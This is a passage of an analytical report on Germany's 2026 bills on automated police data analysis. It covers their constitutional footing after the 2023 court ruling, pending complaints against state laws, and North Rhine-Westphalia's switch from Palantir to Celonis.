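On 29 April 2026 the cabinet adopted three bills. The main one, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), covers most of the work of the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. It does not need the Bundesrat's consent, so the state governments that stopped the 2024 laws cannot veto it. Consent is required for a separate counter-terrorism bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren*.

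The third bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026), would add cross-case data analysis to the code of criminal procedure as section 98e. Because that code applies nationwide, state police forces could use the power too. But the power depends on an existing police platform, so a state without one would gain little at first.

The main bill sets separate conditions for three kinds of work:

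| Provision | Work it covers | What must be present before an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Section 9b, Federal Criminal Police Office | Supporting other police forces as their central office | Suspicion of a serious offence on the phone-tapping list, or facts suggesting that someone will commit such an offence against the state, life, limb, liberty or certain valuable property |
| Section 63c, Federal Criminal Police Office | Guarding senior politicians and other protected people | A danger to their life, limb or liberty, or signs that someone will commit a serious crime against them |
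| Section 58b, Federal Police | Borders, railways, air traffic and related tasks | A danger to the state, life, limb, liberty or certain valuable property, or signs of life-threatening people smuggling or attacks on transport |

Officers could then search for links between people, groups, places, objects and cases, weight and display those links, and analyze stored data statistically. They could use any data their force may already access for its work. For the Federal Criminal Police Office, this includes incident and case files, the information network it shares with other forces, material from seized items and telephone traffic data. The bill forbids a direct connection to the internet or to non-police registers, but officers may add the results of individual queries.

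Under section 9b the police may target an analysis not only at suspects but also at witnesses, victims and contacts, unless those people have overriding interests of their own. A companion power for matching faces against pictures on the internet is stricter and allows a search for a witness only to identify or locate that person. Maria K., the witness in the invented Kassel case, would probably not appear in the federal system, because her details are in Hesse's files and the federal office can analyse only data it can access. A witness in a terrorism case might well appear there.

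At the Federal Criminal Police Office, the president, a deputy or an official qualified to serve as a judge must order each analysis. At the Federal Police, the leadership or a department head at headquarters must order it. Only trained staff may carry out the analysis, and the police must log who accessed the system and whom they targeted. They may not send data to anyone else for the analysis. They may not base a decision that seriously harms someone on automation alone. The federal data protection commissioner must have a chance to comment before the police start using a product.

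The bill lets the police run an analysis without court approval, but it requires a court order, except in emergencies, before they send pictures to a body outside the EU for face matching. The government therefore did not consider judicial approval unworkable in principle.

The bill has no expiry date and provides for no evaluation. In its explanatory notes, the federal government points instead to parliamentary scrutiny, internal supervision, reporting duties and the option of going to court. Legal action is a weak check because few people ever learn of an analysis. Without an evaluation, it would also be hard to answer Ruf's complaint at the hearing that nobody had shown that the software was effective.

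The bill names no supplier. The government describes the powers as neutral on technology and product, so they don't exclude any product either. GFF (2026) concludes that police could use Gotham under them, and nothing in the bill contradicts this. The government told The Left that every IT product must be transparent and leave the state in control of its data, but the bill does not make this a condition of purchase.

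The government's estimates for data analysis alone add up to about €63 million in 2027 and €48 million a year from 2030, including staff. They cover the federal share of the joint platform and the two forces' own costs. Part of the money is for licences, so the government apparently expects to buy at least some of the software.

### The bills and the court's test

The government argues that the 2023 ruling confirmed that such powers are legitimate and that the new provisions meet the ruling's conditions. Its case is strong on the threshold for preventing crime because section 9b, unlike Hesse's old crime-prevention ground, requires facts suggesting that a person will commit a particular kind of serious crime within a foreseeable time. This closely follows the court's definition of an identifiable danger. The reference to property is a little looser, covering property of significant value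 whose preservation is in the public interest. That could include more than the vital infrastructure the court had in mind, unless judges read it narrowly.

One of the alternatives in section 58b is weaker. It is satisfied if a person's behaviour makes a crime concretely probable, even if the police cannot yet say in outline how it will happen. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that test for terrorism in 2016, but the bill also applies it to people smuggling and attacks on transport. Some attacks on transport are terrorism, but people smuggling usually is not.

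The 2023 ruling dealt only with crime prevention, so the government had to argue by analogy for prosecution. The government treats an analysis as comparable to phone tapping and therefore requires suspicion of an offence that is on the list of those that permit phone tapping and is also serious in the individual case. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, considers the thresholds in the criminal procedure bill too low and objects that no judge has to approve the analysis. The government's comparison supports the second objection, since German investigators normally need a court order to tap a phone.

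The bill does much less to limit the data and methods. It does not specify the databases or rule out self-learning systems, although the court had asked laws with a lower threshold to do both. The Humanistische Union's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit*, a joint statement by civil-rights groups, warns that people could not foresee which lawful acts might later make them a "hit". Its examples include reporting a crime and attending a demonstration where police check identities. The bill bars the use of data from bugged homes and covert computer searches for face matching and software training, but allows it in the analysis, subject only to the general rules on reusing such data.

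The bill may still be constitutional. In 2023 the court left open whether a law that requires an identifiable danger must also restrict data and methods, and the government is in effect relying on the court to decide that such a law need not.

Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, criticizes an earlier step, the merging of the databases. The government says the databases must be merged in advance, independently of any case or threshold, because merging them afresh each time would take too long. Botta replies that a permanent pool containing data on victims, witnesses and bystanders is already a serious intrusion, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they set neither a threshold nor time limits for it. The government can partly answer the objection about time limits, because the existing rules on periodically reviewing stored data would still apply. Those rules may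 eventually remove Maria K.'s record from such a pool, but they would not prevent it from being added.

Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, finds that the bills leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. The bill orders the police to ensure that they neither develop nor use discriminatory algorithms, but it does not explain how. The Greens want the police to submit a plan for preventing discriminatory decisions. Their motion accepts that automated analysis can be useful within limits, but asks the government to work out the technology with the data protection commissioner and others before proposing a law.

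The version of the draft that reached parliament requires the police to protect the data against unauthorised access, though it sets no technical standard. GFF therefore overstates its case, at least for that version, when it says the draft has no rules at all against leaks or unauthorised access. Its objection to the training power is stronger. Both federal forces could give personal data to private companies to develop and train software, including self-learning systems, as long as the recipients are bound to secrecy. The ban on sending data elsewhere for analysis would not prevent this. This clause therefore matters at least as much for control of police data as the location of the servers does.

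The Bundestag gave the bills their first reading in July 2026. Opponents presented a petition with more than 167,000 signatures, Baack reported in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (2026). In September both chambers approved a separate reform of the Federal Police Act, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The analysis bill would add section 58b to that reformed act. On 20 October, the latest date for which the status of the analysis powers is confirmed, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still called them "planned". It is unclear whether a final vote took place before December.

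### New state laws and new complaints

In *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, Bäuerle (2026) describes how the ruling set off a wave of legislation well beyond the two states it concerned. He notes that in almost three dozen earlier decisions on the security authorities' information powers, the court had also called for changes rather than rejecting the power in question altogether. If the pattern holds, opponents of the new laws can hope for tighter conditions but are unlikely to get a ban.

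According to Bäuerle, constitutional complaints against two of the new laws, presumably those of Hesse and Bavaria, were already pending in September 2026. The complaint against Hesse's amended law (1 BvR 1557/24) could allow the court to rule on whether a higher threshold is enough by itself. The court may also have to consider police practice again, given reports that Hesse merely hides some hits from officers.

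Bavaria's legal basis is article 61a of its police act, which GFF (2025) challenged on 23 July 2025. GFF argues, among other things, that parliament must settle the essential points itself and that the provision must be clear enough for people to understand. It objects to the provision's references to other statutes, including statutes passed by a different legislature. Bavarians may have to consult federal law to find out when their police can act, and the federal parliament could change those conditions.

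Part of this objection would also apply to the federal bill. To learn whom an analysis under section 9b may target, a reader has to follow references to two other provisions in the same act and several in the Federal Police Act. The list of offences is in the code of criminal procedure. However, the same parliament is responsible for all three laws.

GFF's older complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia concerns a provision that the legislature wrote without the court's guidance. That lack of guidance makes defects more likely, though it does not excuse them.

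### Looking for another supplier

The domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, reportedly chose ArgonOS, from the French company ChapsVision, over Palantir. Deputies of The Left asked the government to confirm this and to explain whether users could trace and reproduce the software's results. The government refused to answer, even in classified form, saying that details of the software would reveal the service's capabilities. Buying from a European company therefore gave parliament no more insight into the product.

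The Left's deputies wrote that a European supplier would not solve the fundamental problems of linking data and generating suspicion automatically. In the 2023 debate Renner, speaking for the party, had concentrated on Palantir as a company, but by 2026 its deputies also objected to the analysis.

The intelligence service works under its own law and has different tasks, so its choice is little evidence of whether ArgonOS would suit a police force. North Rhine-Westphalia is a better test. Its interior minister, the Christian Democrat Herbert Reul, had asked for a European alternative, and on 24 November 2026 his ministry announced that the Munich company Celonis would replace Palantir. Celonis is best known for software that companies use to analyse their business processes.

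Celonis won a Europe-wide tender, and its system will run entirely on the police's own infrastructure, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya'da KRV polisi, ABD'li Palantir yerine yerli yazılım kullanacak*. The ministry said the system would cost less than Palantir's but gave no contract price, so outsiders cannot check the saving. The award weakens the argument that the police have no alternative, because a state force that has worked with Gotham since 2022 judged another product good enough to replace it. Daily use has yet to confirm that judgment.

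Palantir attacked the award and warned of security risks, Schmalenberg reported in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger article *Palantir greift NRW-Entscheidung für Celonis an*. The parties in the state parliament rejected the criticism, according to Schmalenberg's *Palantir-Angriff wird zum Politikum*. Having just lost the contract, Palantir has an obvious interest in calling its successor unsafe, but it also knows the work from several years of supplying the system, so the state would do well to have the concerns checked independently.

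Hesse's Palantir licence is due to end in 2027, according to ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026). Bavaria wants to extend its contract, according to ntv's *Bayern will umstrittene Palantir-Polizeisoftware weiter nutzen* (2026). If it does, German police forces may soon be doing similar work with competing products, so their results and costs could be compared.

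Kelber says such systems shift power from citizens to the state and from the state to private companies. Replacing an American company with a German one may reduce the second shift but not the first. Monroy (2026) likewise argues in *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* that the change does little to address the basic concerns about police surveillance. When Celonis takes over in North Rhine-Westphalia in 2027, the police will still need a legal basis for their searches. Unless the state changes its law, that basis will be section 23(6), which GFF challenged in 2022.
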